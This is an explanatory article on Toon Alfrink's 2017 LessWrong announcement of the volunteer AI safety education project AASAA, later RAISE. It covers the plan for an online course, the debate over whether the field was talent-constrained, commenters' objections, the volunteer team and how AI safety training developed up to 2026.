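# Toon Alfrink's 2017 founding of RAISE and its first plan, AASAA

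## What did Toon Alfrink announce in June 2017?

RAISE (Road to AI Safety Excellence) was a volunteer project that aimed to bring more people into AI safety research, mainly by building an online course. Toon Alfrink, then a bachelor's student in the Netherlands, announced it on the internet forum LessWrong on 15 June 2017 under the name AASAA (Accelerating AI Safety Adoption in Academia). The project stopped in June 2019.

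LessWrong is a public forum where people discuss how to reason well and what risks advanced AI might bring. Members post essays, which readers comment and vote on. In the month of Alfrink's announcement, members wrote about decision theory, cryonics, betting on one's beliefs and OpenAI's new work on training AI from human preferences. Regulars often call themselves rationalists, meaning people who practise thinking more clearly, not followers of a school of philosophy. They also meet in person in a number of cities.

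People on the forum used "AI safety" to mean research on keeping AI systems, especially future and very capable ones, from causing serious harm. The field's boundaries were less clear. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford, kept to the technical core, describing its AI safety work as "researching computer science techniques for building safer artificially intelligent systems" (FHI, 2017). Sotala (2017), in *Cognitive Science/Psychology As a Neglected Approach to AI Safety*, defined the project more loosely, as the challenge of keeping AIs aligned with human values, and argued that psychologists could contribute. Alfrink didn't define the term, and LessWrong readers hardly needed him to, but anyone planning a course on "the field of AI safety" would eventually have to decide what to leave out.

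The field was tiny. Alfrink put it at about 50 researchers. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, estimated in the same year that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. technicalities quotes that figure in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. The project's wiki page, *Road To AI Safety Excellence*, later put the number at about 100. These are all rough estimates, and they broadly agree.

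Money was coming in, though. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and $3.75 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that had worked on the problem longer than almost anyone. Two new sources of grants, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Long-Term Future Fund, opened that year.

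### A student with 10 to 15 hours a week

Alfrink had no part in any of that. Most of what is known about the founder's position in 2017 comes from *RAISE post-mortem* (2019), which Alfrink posted on LessWrong that November, after the project had ended. Alfrink recalled being a bachelor's student "coming out of nowhere", who knew perhaps 20 rationalists in the Netherlands and could spare 10 to 15 hours a week. Alfrink had no dedicated co-founders, no connections to funders and not much technical understanding of AI safety, and described starting from that position as "quixotic".

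Hindsight may have shaped this passage, since Alfrink wrote it as advice to a former self, under the lesson "start with capital", and it lists what was missing. But these are plain facts about Alfrink's own life, and they fit the 2017 announcement, in which Alfrink named no colleague, adviser, funder or institution.

Alfrink did have a local group. The forum notice *New LW Meetup* (4 November 2016) listed Amsterdam among the places where LessWrong readers were meeting for the first time, or for the first time in over a year. The invitation to that gathering, *Meetup #5*, said that "Toon and Tim" would teach some techniques from the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. Three weeks later, according to the notice for *Meetup #7*, Toon was to speak about the mistaken idea that rationality and emotion are opposites. The theme for January 2017, in *Meetup #9*, was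 the mathematician Richard Hamming's habit of asking experts in other fields what their important problems were and why they weren't working on them.

The group turned to AI with its Amsterdam meetup on 19 February 2017. The topic was "Friendly AI", an older forum term for AI that reliably acts in humanity's interest. The notice began with the statement that AI timelines (guesses about how long it will take to build AI that matches people in every area) had shortened. The group planned to spend the afternoon brainstorming ways "to save, well, our lives".

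The project later gave a similar account of its origin, in which LessWrong Netherlands met to brainstorm about how to make a real difference in AI safety. The February meeting fits that description, but nothing firmly links the two, and the group may well have held more than one such session. In the later account, the members already thought academia was unfit to give AI safety the attention it deserves, so they decided to take matters into their own hands. Yet four months after the February meetup, Alfrink was presenting universities as the place where the whole effort should end up. The members may have disagreed, but it seems more likely that the later account includes an opinion the team hadn't yet formed when it started.

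When a reader of the post-mortem asked why the project had seemed like a good idea, Alfrink gave three reasons. One was naivety about how much work goes into an online course. Alfrink had been a student assistant to a professor who met the assistants to plan an entire course the day before it began. By 2019 Alfrink could see that the comparison was poor, because that course already had a syllabus and a well-understood subject with clear edges, while AI safety in 2017 had neither. The explanation is more than a later rationalisation, because while the project was still running, volunteers could read on the wiki page that university courses are often "created on the fly by one person in a matter of weeks".

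Another reason was urgency. Alfrink had visited Berkeley around that time, and people there were passing on a new prediction that the singularity was only 15 years off, in about 2032. (The singularity is the point at which AI surpasses human abilities and further progress escapes human control.) Alfrink felt there was no choice but to start "moving mountains right there and then". In 2019, Alfrink described this as being too impressed by "the fad of the day".

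Finally, Alfrink intended the project to be simple and limited in scope, not a full-blown charity, but each step towards making it bigger felt logical at the time. The post-mortem also gives a less flattering motive, the need "to be personally relevant", which Alfrink thought everyone has to some extent and could satisfy with less effort by organising meetups. Alfrink admitted to not being very good at recognising such motives in oneself, so none of these reasons should carry too much weight, though the student-assistant story has the best support.

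### The path that was missing

In a short post, *Announcing AASAA*, Alfrink (2017) began with the field's 50 researchers and wrote that the number should be drastically higher. He called the field "mostly talent-constrained", meaning that it lacked able people more than money. The rest of the post describes two problems, labelled A and B, and a plan with two phases labelled the same way.

Alfrink titled Problem A "the missing step from zero to hero". He had spoken to many intelligent and motivated people who felt that AI was urgent and were willing to change careers, but who could not reach the point of doing research. The way up was "lonely, arduous, long, and uncertain". Newcomers had to learn each concept from the paper in which it first appeared. These papers were "undistilled", meaning that they were written for other specialists and nobody had since rewritten them as clear explanations.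 Unless they were lucky, newcomers also had no one to ask. Even those who got through all of it had no guarantee of being good enough to earn a living or contribute anything useful. Only people with a high tolerance for risk, or a perfect safety net, could fully commit.

In 2017, newcomers could already find out what to read. Sotala, writing ten days before Alfrink, noted that all the advice on entering the field recommended computer science and mathematics, and pointed to an 80,000 Hours syllabus with a matching reading list. Alfrink's complaint was that newcomers then had to work through hard papers alone.

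Alfrink wanted entry to the field to feel more like "It's a small world", the Disney park ride in which visitors sit in a boat that carries them round a fixed course. The post contains three proposals for getting there:

- a tested path with signposts along the way, so that people can see and measure their progress;
- social reinforcement, so that the instinct to conform helps learners instead of holding them back;
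- high-quality explanations of the material, to make learning faster, easier and therefore cheap.

The point about conformity is the least obvious of these. Someone who studies AI safety alone, among friends who find it strange, has to resist the wish to fit in, but in a group where everyone is studying it, that wish becomes a reason to carry on.

All three proposals make studying easier, but they do much less about the worry that a person might master the material and still find no paid work. A good course can shorten the time someone risks, and signposts might let a person who is struggling find out early and stop. However, Alfrink proposed nothing in June 2017 that would create research posts.

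### The universities

Problem B is "the giant unrelenting research machine that we don't use", meaning academia. Alfrink argued that most researchers build their careers there, and that the typical academic encounters various topics as a student, picks one that seems especially interesting, and keeps working on it. If that is right, few academics will work on a subject they never encountered as students. Alfrink had found AI safety very interesting, and concluded that it was unpopular only because so few students had come across it. Alfrink expected that a sizable number would end up working on it if they were introduced to it early.

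This is a large conclusion to draw from one person's experience. People who come to like an unusual subject on their own are not representative of students, and a field can stay small for other reasons, such as a shortage of supervisors or jobs. Alfrink saw at least part of this problem and added in brackets that the assumption "should be checked".

The second half of the argument is about temperament. AI safety was in an "innovator phase", Alfrink's label for a field that so far attracts only people who will take risks and direct themselves, and who can therefore get by with little guidance or supporting infrastructure. Alfrink warned such people against the typical mind fallacy, the error of assuming that other people's minds work like one's own. Innovators who had found their own way in might expect everybody else to do the same, and more cautious people would not. Academia could give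 them the support they needed. (In a second stored version of *Announcing AASAA* the innovators are "risk-averse" where the announcement has "risk-tolerant", which must be a slip, because the argument makes no sense that way round.)

Four months earlier, Raemon (2017) had described the field similarly in *What Should the Average EA Do About AI Alignment?*, which asked what to tell people who were convinced that AI was probably the most important problem but unsure whether they had the talent to help. ("EA" stands for effective altruist, someone who tries to do as much good as possible with their time and money, and "AI alignment" is a near-synonym for AI safety.) Raemon described a popular view that the field needed clever, self-directed thinkers, and that nobody could tell them what to do because nobody knew. Raemon thought this made some sense, but that only a few sorts of people could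 realistically contribute in that way. Alfrink wanted to change the conditions so that other sorts of people could contribute too.

### Two phases and a call for help

The post describes the plan in two lines. In phase A, the project would distill the field into a high-quality MOOC called "Introduction to AI safety". A MOOC, or massive open online course, is open to anyone over the internet and usually made up of recorded lectures and exercises. In phase B, the project would use the MOOC as a proof of concept to convince universities to teach the subject.

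The MOOC was therefore both the path itself for the career-changers of problem A and a demonstration for universities. Presumably it would show that someone could organise the material into a course and that students would want to take it, though Alfrink didn't spell this out. Building the course first meant that it could help people studying on their own even if no university ever adopted it. It also meant that adoption in academia, the goal in the project's name, had to wait until the volunteers had built something good enough to show a department. The post's full title qualifies that goal by adding "(and elsewhere)" after "Academia".

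Alfrink gave no timetable, budget or syllabus, did not say which universities to approach or how, and did not ask for money. Alfrink wrote that the project was "bottlenecked for volunteers and ideas", and people who wanted to help, "even if just by sharing perspective", could fill in a form to get an invitation to the project's Slack group chat. Asking for this kind of help was reasonable for a student with a few free hours a week and a project meant to stay small.

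The post has 19 comments and 23 points, the eleventh-highest score among LessWrong's posts of June 2017. The month's top post has 104 points. More than 80 people signed up to volunteer in the project's early days.

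## Why did Alfrink think AI safety lacked researchers, and was that right?

The plan depended on an account of why the field was so small. Put in order, the claims in *Announcing AASAA* form a chain:

1. AI safety lacks able people more than it lacks money.
2. Many able people already want to work on it.
3. Undistilled papers, a lack of guidance and the risk of ending up without paid work keep them out.
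4. The field is in an innovator phase, so cautious people won't come without support.
5. Students stay away mainly because they have never come across the subject.
6. A good course, followed by university teaching, would remove these barriers.

Alfrink's claim that the field lacked people matters more than his claim about students. If he was wrong about students, a course could still help people who were already keen, but if the field didn't lack people, the course would prepare them for jobs that didn't exist.

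### The evidence for a talent constraint

One reader of the announcement asked for evidence that the field was mostly talent-constrained. Alfrink quoted a passage about funders who couldn't find enough researchers, but admitted that it dated from November 2015, "so let me know if I should update". The reader replied that top-level talent was probably hard to get, but that rather more people might have the skills for a PhD in the area, and that PhD places seemed very competitive. The reader added that this impression came from a single conversation.

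Alfrink's passage appears word for word in Benjamin Todd's 2015 article for 80,000 Hours, *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. Todd reported that FHI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge had raised large academic grants but might not be able to fill all their positions. Elon Musk had given $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, the amount it thought the remaining good proposals needed. Todd also knew of other funders, including billionaires, who wanted to pay for safety research but thought there were too few people to do it. He thought higher salaries wouldn't help much, because the skills took many years to gain and few people were interested.

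This is decent evidence for 2015. The Open Philanthropy grant is the strongest part, since that funder had far more money to give and stopped when it ran out of proposals it rated highly. The rest is weaker, because Todd wrote only that the institutes "may not" fill their posts and did not name the billionaires. The same passage also mentions funders who held back because they doubted that anyone could make progress on the problem and wanted to see someone do it first. A course for beginners would not have done much to persuade them.

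Todd defined a cause as constrained by a type of talent if adding one paid worker with that talent would create much more progress than adding funding equal to the worker's salary. One can estimate this by asking leaders in a field how much money they would give up for a good hire. When 80,000 Hours put a question of this kind to four biomedical professors, none of them valued a really good researcher at less than about £100,000 a year in grant money, and two named figures in the millions. Todd gave no such figure for AI safety.

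The X is easy to leave out, as Alfrink did when he wrote "mostly talent-constrained". With the X put back, the reader's doubt and Todd's claim can both be true. Todd wrote of science in general that many researchers fail to get academic posts for lack of money, while many of the best do get them and are much more productive than the median. So a field can turn away competent applicants and still badly need people. 80,000 Hours later took some of the blame for the confusion in *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (2018), writing that problem areas are rarely short of talent in general but are short of specific skills.

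### Research debt

Alfrink's complaint about undistilled papers owes a lot to *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), an article published in the online journal *Distill* three months before the announcement. Alfrink had found it in MIRI's newsletter and linked to it, and RAISE later named it as an inspiration on its forum profile. Olah and Carter write that people see the climb to a research-level understanding as "an intellectual pilgrimage", and Alfrink similarly wrote that the way into AI safety "is like a pilgrimage".

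The term is modelled on technical debt, programmers' name for shortcuts that save time now and cause trouble later. Getting an idea across takes effort, which Olah and Carter call interpretive labour, and either the writer or the reader has to supply it. A writer who does the minimum saves effort once, but every reader then has to make up for it. An average blog post by Olah had more than 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save about 30 hours in total. Research debt builds up when writers keep leaving this work undone.

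Everyone in a research field both writes and reads. If N researchers all try to follow one another's work, the effort for each is roughly a + bN, where a is the effort of explaining one's own ideas and b is the effort of understanding one colleague's. As the field grows, reading takes up most of that effort, until nobody can keep up and people specialise more narrowly. If researchers put more effort into explaining their ideas, they can reduce b, and the field can then grow larger before it fragments.

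*Distillation and research debt*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists poor exposition, undigested ideas, and bad abstractions and notation as forms of research debt. Better writing fixes poor exposition, but it can't fully explain an idea that researchers haven't finished working out. Olah and Carter consider undigested ideas natural when the ideas are new, as most were in AI safety in 2017. They also warn that distilling an idea can take as much understanding as discovering it, and that non-experts can't do it. Alfrink's readers had their own views on whether non-experts could.

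All this explains well why learning the field from papers was slow, but it doesn't establish that hard papers kept people out. Olah and Carter argue from experience, without measurements, and their main example is mathematics, which they say "countless minds" have learned despite centuries of research debt. A mathematics student usually has teachers, classmates and a recognised career ahead. Alfrink's would-be researchers had none of these, and guidance and the prospect of a salary may have mattered more than how clearly the papers were written.

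A later course suggests the same. In November 2021, Alfrink added a note to *RAISE post-mortem* about AGI Safety Fundamentals, a Cambridge course that promised to succeed where RAISE had not. Its organisers used existing materials and concentrated on delivering them, and Alfrink was "honestly perplexed" at not having thought of that. But by then people had been writing about AI safety for four more years, and the materials available may have been much easier to read than those of 2017.

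### Cautious people and students who had never heard of it

If Alfrink was right about the innovator phase, more people should have come forward once there was something organised to join, and they did. MATS, a fellowship that places newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. MATS (2026) counted about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, and MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that a cohort has room for about 120 fellows.

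These figures also fit the claim that many people want to do this work. They are a weaker test of the innovator argument, because AI changed so much between 2017 and 2026 that far more people now worry about it and there are far more jobs. Some of the 2,200 would presumably have sought this work without any fellowship to apply to. But filling in an application is a much smaller gamble than giving up a job to read papers alone, and that difference does support Alfrink.

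AI safety may since have come to attract cautious people, whereas Alfrink thought in 2017 that it had attracted only bold ones. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations and training programmes had published about hiring over roughly three years, suggests that people who devote their careers to reducing risk may not much like taking risks themselves, and that this may limit how many start new organisations. This is only a guess, and the review found no solid evidence that founders are scarce.

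Alfrink did not check the claim about exposure. Todd's remark that "few people are interested in the research" doesn't settle it, because that could be true whether students had never heard of AI safety or had heard of it and weren't interested. Testing the claim properly would mean teaching the subject to a class that hadn't signed up out of prior interest, then counting how many of them worked on it some years later.

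The available evidence comes from people who chose to join AI safety groups or programs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* credits university AI safety groups with reaching a great many promising students and bringing them into the field. It also cites a figure from MATS that 80% of those who took part in its program before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. Students who join such groups are already curious, though, and MATS selects its fellows from many keen applicants. Exposure clearly works on some people, but it is unknown how many ordinary computer science students it would win over, and Alfrink's "sizable amount" depended on them.

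### Beginners and the people who train them

A shortage of beginners and a shortage of senior researchers are hard to tell apart from outside, because both leave good projects undone, but a course for beginners can fix only the first. Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers who can each take on two newcomers a year, which makes 200 places. A course that prepares 50 more people would double the intake if only 50 suitable people were already applying, but it wouldn't raise the intake at all if 2,000 were, because every place would already be filled.

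Teaching beginners might ease a shortage of mentors in two ways. Well-prepared newcomers should take up less of a supervisor's time. They can also become senior researchers themselves, and anyone a course brought in around 2017 could have had nine years of experience by 2026. Alfrink's wish for more beginners therefore looks rather better over that period than it does from year to year. But lectures can't teach most of what makes someone senior. In interviews that MATS held with employers and funders in late 2025, "research taste" was perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. It means the ability to spot promising directions, keep a project to a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance.

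People were already describing this kind of shortage while RAISE was running. *EA is vetting-constrained*, a 2019 post that first appeared anonymously, observed that effective altruism had billions of dollars and plenty of talented people who couldn't find work in it. It mainly blamed understaffed grant-makers, who couldn't assess new projects in time. A commenter who had made grants at Open Philanthropy thought many projects also needed advice, a sharper focus or help finding a team. This commenter wanted more experienced grant-makers and mentors. Another commenter, who had AI alignment among other areas in mind, thought the scarcest thing was the time of senior people with expertise and good judgement. Most of this discussion concerned effective altruism as a whole, so it's only indirect evidence about AI safety, but it suggests that by 2019 "talent-constrained" had become a poor description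 of what a newcomer would face.

Some readers noticed a gap between the problem Alfrink had identified and his proposed solution. When the team asked for money in *Raising funds to establish a new AI safety charity* (2018), one reader asked why introductory material for career-changers was the best way to fix the talent gap, rather than making it easier for computer science PhD students to work on safety. This was a good question because those students generally had a supervisor and an income already, so two of the barriers on Alfrink's list were much lower for them. They were also several years closer to becoming mentors themselves.

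Near the end of the project, according to *RAISE post-mortem*, an insider told the team that AI safety needed to grow in quality more than in quantity. The insider argued that there was already a lot of low-quality research, that the field had to hold itself to high standards, and that lowering the bar for a research-level understanding wouldn't solve that. Alfrink doesn't name the insider or any of the low-quality research, so this is one person's view, reported secondhand. Still, it led Alfrink to consider RAISE less important than before.

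A clear explanation "lowers the bar" only by making a given level of understanding easier to reach, not by lowering the level itself. The objection therefore works against clear explanations only if the difficulty of the papers separates people who will do good research from those who won't. Leong (2019), in *Why were people skeptical about RAISE?*, listed a similar thought among the possible reasons for doubting the project, namely that anyone capable of contributing significantly wouldn't need an on-ramp. This may be partly right, because research consists largely of working things out without help. But hard papers and no salary also select for people with savings, free time and a tolerance for being alone, which was Alfrink's original complaint.

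The objection is stronger because somebody senior must read the extra people's weak papers and sort the applicants, which uses up the time that was already scarce. The team had thought about sorting. On its wiki page, *Road To AI Safety Excellence*, it imagined a future in which students would attempt open problems as assignments, and one competent recruiter would go through the results and pick out those with high potential. Everyone who finished would also get a polished certificate. The recruiter was a better idea than the certificate, judging by what employers told MATS years later. They put most trust in having worked with a candidate themselves, or in a strong recommendation from a colleague who had, and much less in credentials.

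### What is scarce now

Alfrink wanted drastically more AI safety researchers, and the field has since grown drastically. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts it at about 600 full-time workers on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from the same author's 2022 estimates of 300 and 100. The author estimated the figures from organisations' staff pages, LinkedIn and published research, finishing with "an intuitive guess". Readers thought the counts for Anthropic and Google DeepMind looked low. One inferred from the author's earlier corrections that the true total might be 50% higher, or even double.

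Employers still say they can't find the people they need, but they no longer mean beginners. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described many talented junior researchers and too few senior ones to supervise them. Money doesn't quickly fix this, because each senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before the quality of the work drops. Organisations therefore hire people who need hardly any supervision, which leaves promising candidates little chance to gain experience. AI tools make matters worse for juniors, who often accept badly designed AI-written code that experienced engineers would recognise as such. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

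*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which uses material gathered in late April 2026, estimates that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships that year, more than three times the whole technical workforce in the 2025 count. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet many also leave places unfilled. Either fewer applicants are suitable than their number suggests, or the programmes are bad at spotting the suitable ones. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that the second happens often enough for programmes to lose good candidates.

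The gaps are in other roles. The same review describes research managers and senior operations staff as particularly hard to find, and cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 grant-makers worldwide work on AI safety, handing out hundreds of millions of dollars a year between them. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) adds founders, mid-career professionals and executives who have managed teams of 30 or more, and points out that a good research manager needn't be a great researcher. Alfrink's proposed introductory course for aspiring researchers would produce hardly any of these people.

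Much of this evidence comes from MATS and Ryan Kidd, who helps run it. The 80,000 Hours article reports a conversation with Kidd, and the 2026 review also relies heavily on him and MATS, as its author warns. MATS has a reason to describe the field as short of people, and MATS (2026) did so when it invited applications for its autumn fellowship, calling the reduction of risks from powerful AI one of the world's most "talent-constrained challenges". But because MATS trains junior researchers, it gains nothing by saying that there are more of them than the field can supervise, so that part of its account is easier to believe.

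## Who answered the call, and what did readers object to?

The 19 comments under *Announcing AASAA* were mostly friendly, and none argued that AI safety should stay small. One reader wanted evidence that a talent shortage was limiting the field, and the others with doubts asked how Alfrink would carry out the plan.

### Who should explain the research

The first commenter liked both the project and the article on research debt. This reader wrote that some of the complexity of research is essential, because it involves many interdependent ideas, but a lot of it is accidental. When the reader had said so before, people typically answered, "just admit that you suck at research". The reader admitted it, and thought this made the accidental complexity easier to notice. In the reader's view, poor explanations were the default, since people who excel at research don't usually excel at explaining.

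Another reader agreed that research debt was a huge problem but distrusted the idea of dedicated explainers. The best explanations this reader knew came from researchers who did some explaining on the side. Mathematicians had taught some of the reader's high school maths, with lasting effect, and the reader compared students to torches that only another torch can light. The reader suggested that perhaps MIRI should make its researchers spend half their time writing explanations, then rate how popular these were. The reply was that universities get some of their worst teachers this way, people who hate teaching and are unpleasant to learn from, and that a clear explanation saves the learner time whoever wrote it.

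This was a serious problem for Alfrink, who was recruiting volunteers, not researchers. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, found the job hard that same summer when he tried to assess MIRI's attempt to describe, from first principles, how an AI system should reason and make decisions. Dewey (2017), *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, reports that Open Philanthropy staff talked to MIRI and spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for this research, but still found the results neither very understandable nor persuasive. Dewey fell back on a simpler argument, and one reader called the finished post among the most useful introductions to MIRI's work they had read. So someone outside a research group could explain its work well, but Dewey had expert advisers, access to the researchers and a great deal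 of paid time.

Alfrink's volunteers had much less of all three. According to the wiki page *Road To AI Safety Excellence*, they found it "tricky" to reach a high-level understanding of a topic alone, so they formed a study group. In *looking for ai safety experts to provide high level guidance*, the team later asked experts to suggest a structure for part of the course and papers for each subsection. Checking the lecture scripts was optional, because the team knew that experts had little time. Alfrink recalled in *RAISE post-mortem* that researchers readily gave advice on which topics to cover. However, a beginner may still summarise well-chosen papers incorrectly.

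The project did find one experienced explainer, Robert Miles, who made YouTube videos about AI safety and joined as the lecturer. By the time Alfrink wrote the post-mortem, Miles had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and was going to keep making educational material. The commenter's objection therefore seems stronger against explainers who are still learning the subject than against people who explain things for a living.

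### What to call it and whom to teach

One reader asked Alfrink to call the subject "AGI safety", after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person can. The reader thought that using the term consistently would help people see that the worry went beyond the deep learning systems of the day and other narrow AI, though the reader considered studying the safety of those systems a good stepping stone. Someone replied "No-doom-AGI", presumably as a joke, and the project kept the term "AI safety".

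The choice of term mattered more for a project that hoped to reach universities. A department could call a course on making image classifiers more reliable "AI safety" and leave out everything that made the matter urgent to Alfrink. But "AGI" might have put off academics who thought such systems were far away.

A firmer piece of advice was to recruit talented young people, ideally those still at university or at most a few years out, rather than mid-career professionals. Alfrink agreed, although the announcement had opened with people willing to switch careers. A student can choose a thesis topic or a PhD with AI safety in mind, whereas someone of 40 may have to give up a salary and start again. Recruiting at universities has since become common. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, call university groups "among the most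 reliable producers of AI safety talent", though they were looking for founders for more of them. They also write that dozens of top universities that could sustain a group don't have one. But the advice had a drawback that was hard to see in 2017. The field is now short of managers and mentors, and people from other careers may already know how to run a team.

Another reader asked how difficult the course would be and what students would need to know beforehand, and doubted that it could be easy enough for everyone interested. Alfrink replied that this was still uncertain. Some AI safety topics needed only algebra, others needed logic, machine learning or category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics), and there were some that nobody had formalized at all. Other fields of applied mathematics had the same problem, so Alfrink expected to "steal a solution" from one of them.

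By January 2018 the team had identified five technical prerequisites: probability theory, decision and game theory, computability theory, logic and linear algebra. It planned to cover them in separate articles or send students to an existing course. The team had thus answered the reader's question, which was justified because those five subjects could easily take up a year of a mathematics degree.

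Somebody also proposed a list of topics for bachelor's and master's theses. Another commenter pointed to the research agendas that organisations had already published, and the reply was that outsiders can't easily tell which problems are tractable enough for a bachelor's thesis. The thread stopped there, which is a pity, because a thesis needs only one student and one willing supervisor, and introduces both to the subject. The list may have been the easiest way into a university that anyone suggested. But someone who knew the field well would have had to choose the topics, and such people were already scarce.

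### How to convince academics

In the comment where he agreed about recruiting students, Alfrink also admitted that "the 'convince academics' part of the plan is still a bit vague". He didn't know how new fields become fashionable in academia, or how to find out. He wrote that he'd "love to know", but nobody in the thread told him. For now, the project was concentrating on the MOOC, which he considered "plenty of value in itself".

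This was a large gap in a project called Accelerating AI Safety Adoption in Academia. The announcement covered the second phase in a single line. Even if the finished MOOC had impressed a department, it would still have needed a lecturer who knew the subject, a place for it in the degree, and some confidence that it was respectable research, none of which lecture videos supply.

If academics mostly work on subjects they met as students, as Alfrink held, then few will work on AI safety until someone teaches it, and few can teach it until some of them work on it. The MOOC was supposed to break this circle from outside academia. It might have done so if students had taken it, gone on to PhDs and eventually taught their own courses, but that would have taken a decade or so, and Alfrink was in a hurry. By early 2018, the wiki page described persuading academics to model a course on the project's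 own only as what the next step "could be".

Universities have since begun to teach the subject without the project's help. In autumn 2025 the computer scientist Boaz Barak taught CS 2881r, a course on AI safety and alignment, at Harvard. He described the first few weeks on LessWrong (boazbarak 2025, *Learnings from AI safety course so far*). The class included undergraduates and graduate students, among them scientists, engineers and lawyers. They commented on the reading online before each lecture, and at most lectures a group of students presented a small experiment on that day's topic. Barak had feared that the groups wouldn't have time to do anything, but he was pleasantly surprised. Office hours, which usually attract hardly anyone, often turned into long discussions about the future of AI.

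The lectures ranged from training methods and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) to economics and regulation. Barak called the course a "tasting menu" and worried that it covered no topic in depth and that students learned less when the lectures became philosophical. An "Introduction to AI safety" in 2017 would have had the same problems, with less research to draw on.

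The Harvard course is good evidence for Alfrink's belief that a university could teach AI safety and that students from quite different subjects would want to take it. It doesn't settle the question of exposure, because these students chose the course.

The course gives much less support to the idea that a MOOC could win universities over. Barak already worked part-time on OpenAI's alignment team while holding a post at Harvard, and he did not credit RAISE or any other online course. He seems to have taught the subject because he was already researching it. By 2025 an established academic could work on alignment for a leading AI company, which was far less common when Alfrink was asking how fields become fashionable. That change may be part of the answer, though one course can't establish that. Barak also saw a possible conflict of interest, since it was easier to get speakers from OpenAI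 than from elsewhere, but the confirmed guests included researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several independent organisations.

One of them was Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, whom Alfrink had thanked in 2019 as one of RAISE's outsized contributors. This is only a weak link between the two courses, and there is no sign that RAISE was involved in the invitation.

The order at Harvard was also the reverse of Alfrink's. Barak taught the course there and put it online for everyone else, starting with the slides and a video of the first lecture. *CS 2881*, a short notice on his blog, linked to them.

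A smaller example comes from Alfrink's home country, where a PhD student at the University of Amsterdam wrote *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*. The student reported that one faculty member wanted to design a course that would include scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check), and that four others were at least starting to read about the risks with an open mind. The student called this "weak evidence" of growing interest, and added that academics mostly read papers, so the best ideas on LessWrong had to reach them as papers. If so, a good survey paper might have done more for phase two in 2017 than a set of lecture videos.

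### How word got around

Supporters did a little to spread the news. One commenter added the project to LessWrong's wiki under its full original name. On 17 June 2017, two days after the announcement, somebody mentioned a new effort to improve the "pipeline" into AGI safety in a comment on Sotala's Effective Altruism Forum article, which had argued that psychologists could contribute. The commenter was trying to "champion a broad view" of the field that included psychology, and asked whether anyone would provide digested content.

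The writer also wanted an "exit" from the pipeline for people with a psychology background, and wondered whether FHI might be the place. The question was a practical version of the worry about paid work at the end of the pipeline, and no one replied to it.

On 9 July the project came up in the discussion of Dewey's post. A reader had asked where to donate to support AI safety if they disagreed with MIRI's approach. Among several suggestions, one commenter mentioned a group they were loosely affiliated with that was "trying to make a MOOC about ai safety". Alfrink hadn't asked for donations.

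These two comments earned five and two points, and a third, in LessWrong's open thread on 1 July, earned none. The highest-scoring post that linked to the announcement earned 107 points in February 2018. In it, the author explained why they prioritized a different cause.

### Eighty sign-ups and a much smaller team

The organisers couldn't get most of the more than 80 people who had signed up to show up consistently. That sounds worse than it may have been. Alfrink had also invited people who only wanted to share their views, and filling in a form takes a minute, so some of the 80 probably never intended to do regular work. The team even had a name for this role, "armchair advice", with no minimum commitment. On 31 January 2018 the wiki page gave the following roles and hours:

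| Role | Who held it | Technical understanding required | Minimum time per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full responsibility | Five people | Superficial | 1 full day |
| Content developer | Nobody (paid position) | Near-complete | 2 full days |
| Lecturer | Robert Miles | Thorough | 1 full day |
| Study group member | Thirteen people | None | 4 hours |
| Software developer | Nobody named | Not stated | 2 days |
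| Armchair adviser | "Lots of people" | Not stated | None |

The team was also looking for help with animation, publicity and legal work. It knew so little about legal work that the volunteer's first task would be to write the job description.

Toon Alfrink, Veerle de Goederen, Remmelt Ellen, Johannes Heidecke and Mati Roy had full responsibility, which meant taking on almost any task that nobody else would do. Alfrink, de Goederen and Heidecke also belonged to the study group, as did Miles. The other members were Tim Bakker, Ofer Givoli, Rupert McCallum, Roland Pihlakas, Tom Rutten, Nandi Schoots, Tarn Somervell Fletcher, Louie Terrill and Philine Widmer. In total, 15 people had named roles, fewer than one for every five sign-ups.

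The team had just changed what it asked of volunteers. The edit history of *Road To AI Safety Excellence* shows that full responsibility had previously meant working at least two days a week. People who wrote course material had needed a thorough understanding of the subject but could give as little as two hours. The study group took over that work, and its members needed no technical understanding but had to give at least four hours. This made it easier to find members, and regular meetings may have helped them keep going. It also made the content developer more important, because that person was supposed to review everything the group produced, but the post was vacant.

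Thirteen people working four hours a week each come to 52 hours, more than one full-time job. But all 13 had to learn the material in the evenings or at weekends, while a single full-time employee would have learned it once, and some of the 13 then left. In its 2018 appeal for money, the team blamed high turnover on the lack of a contract holding people to their commitments. The organisers were constantly introducing new volunteers to the work, which took time from everything else. They also couldn't plan far ahead because they didn't know how many people would come to the study group over the following weeks.

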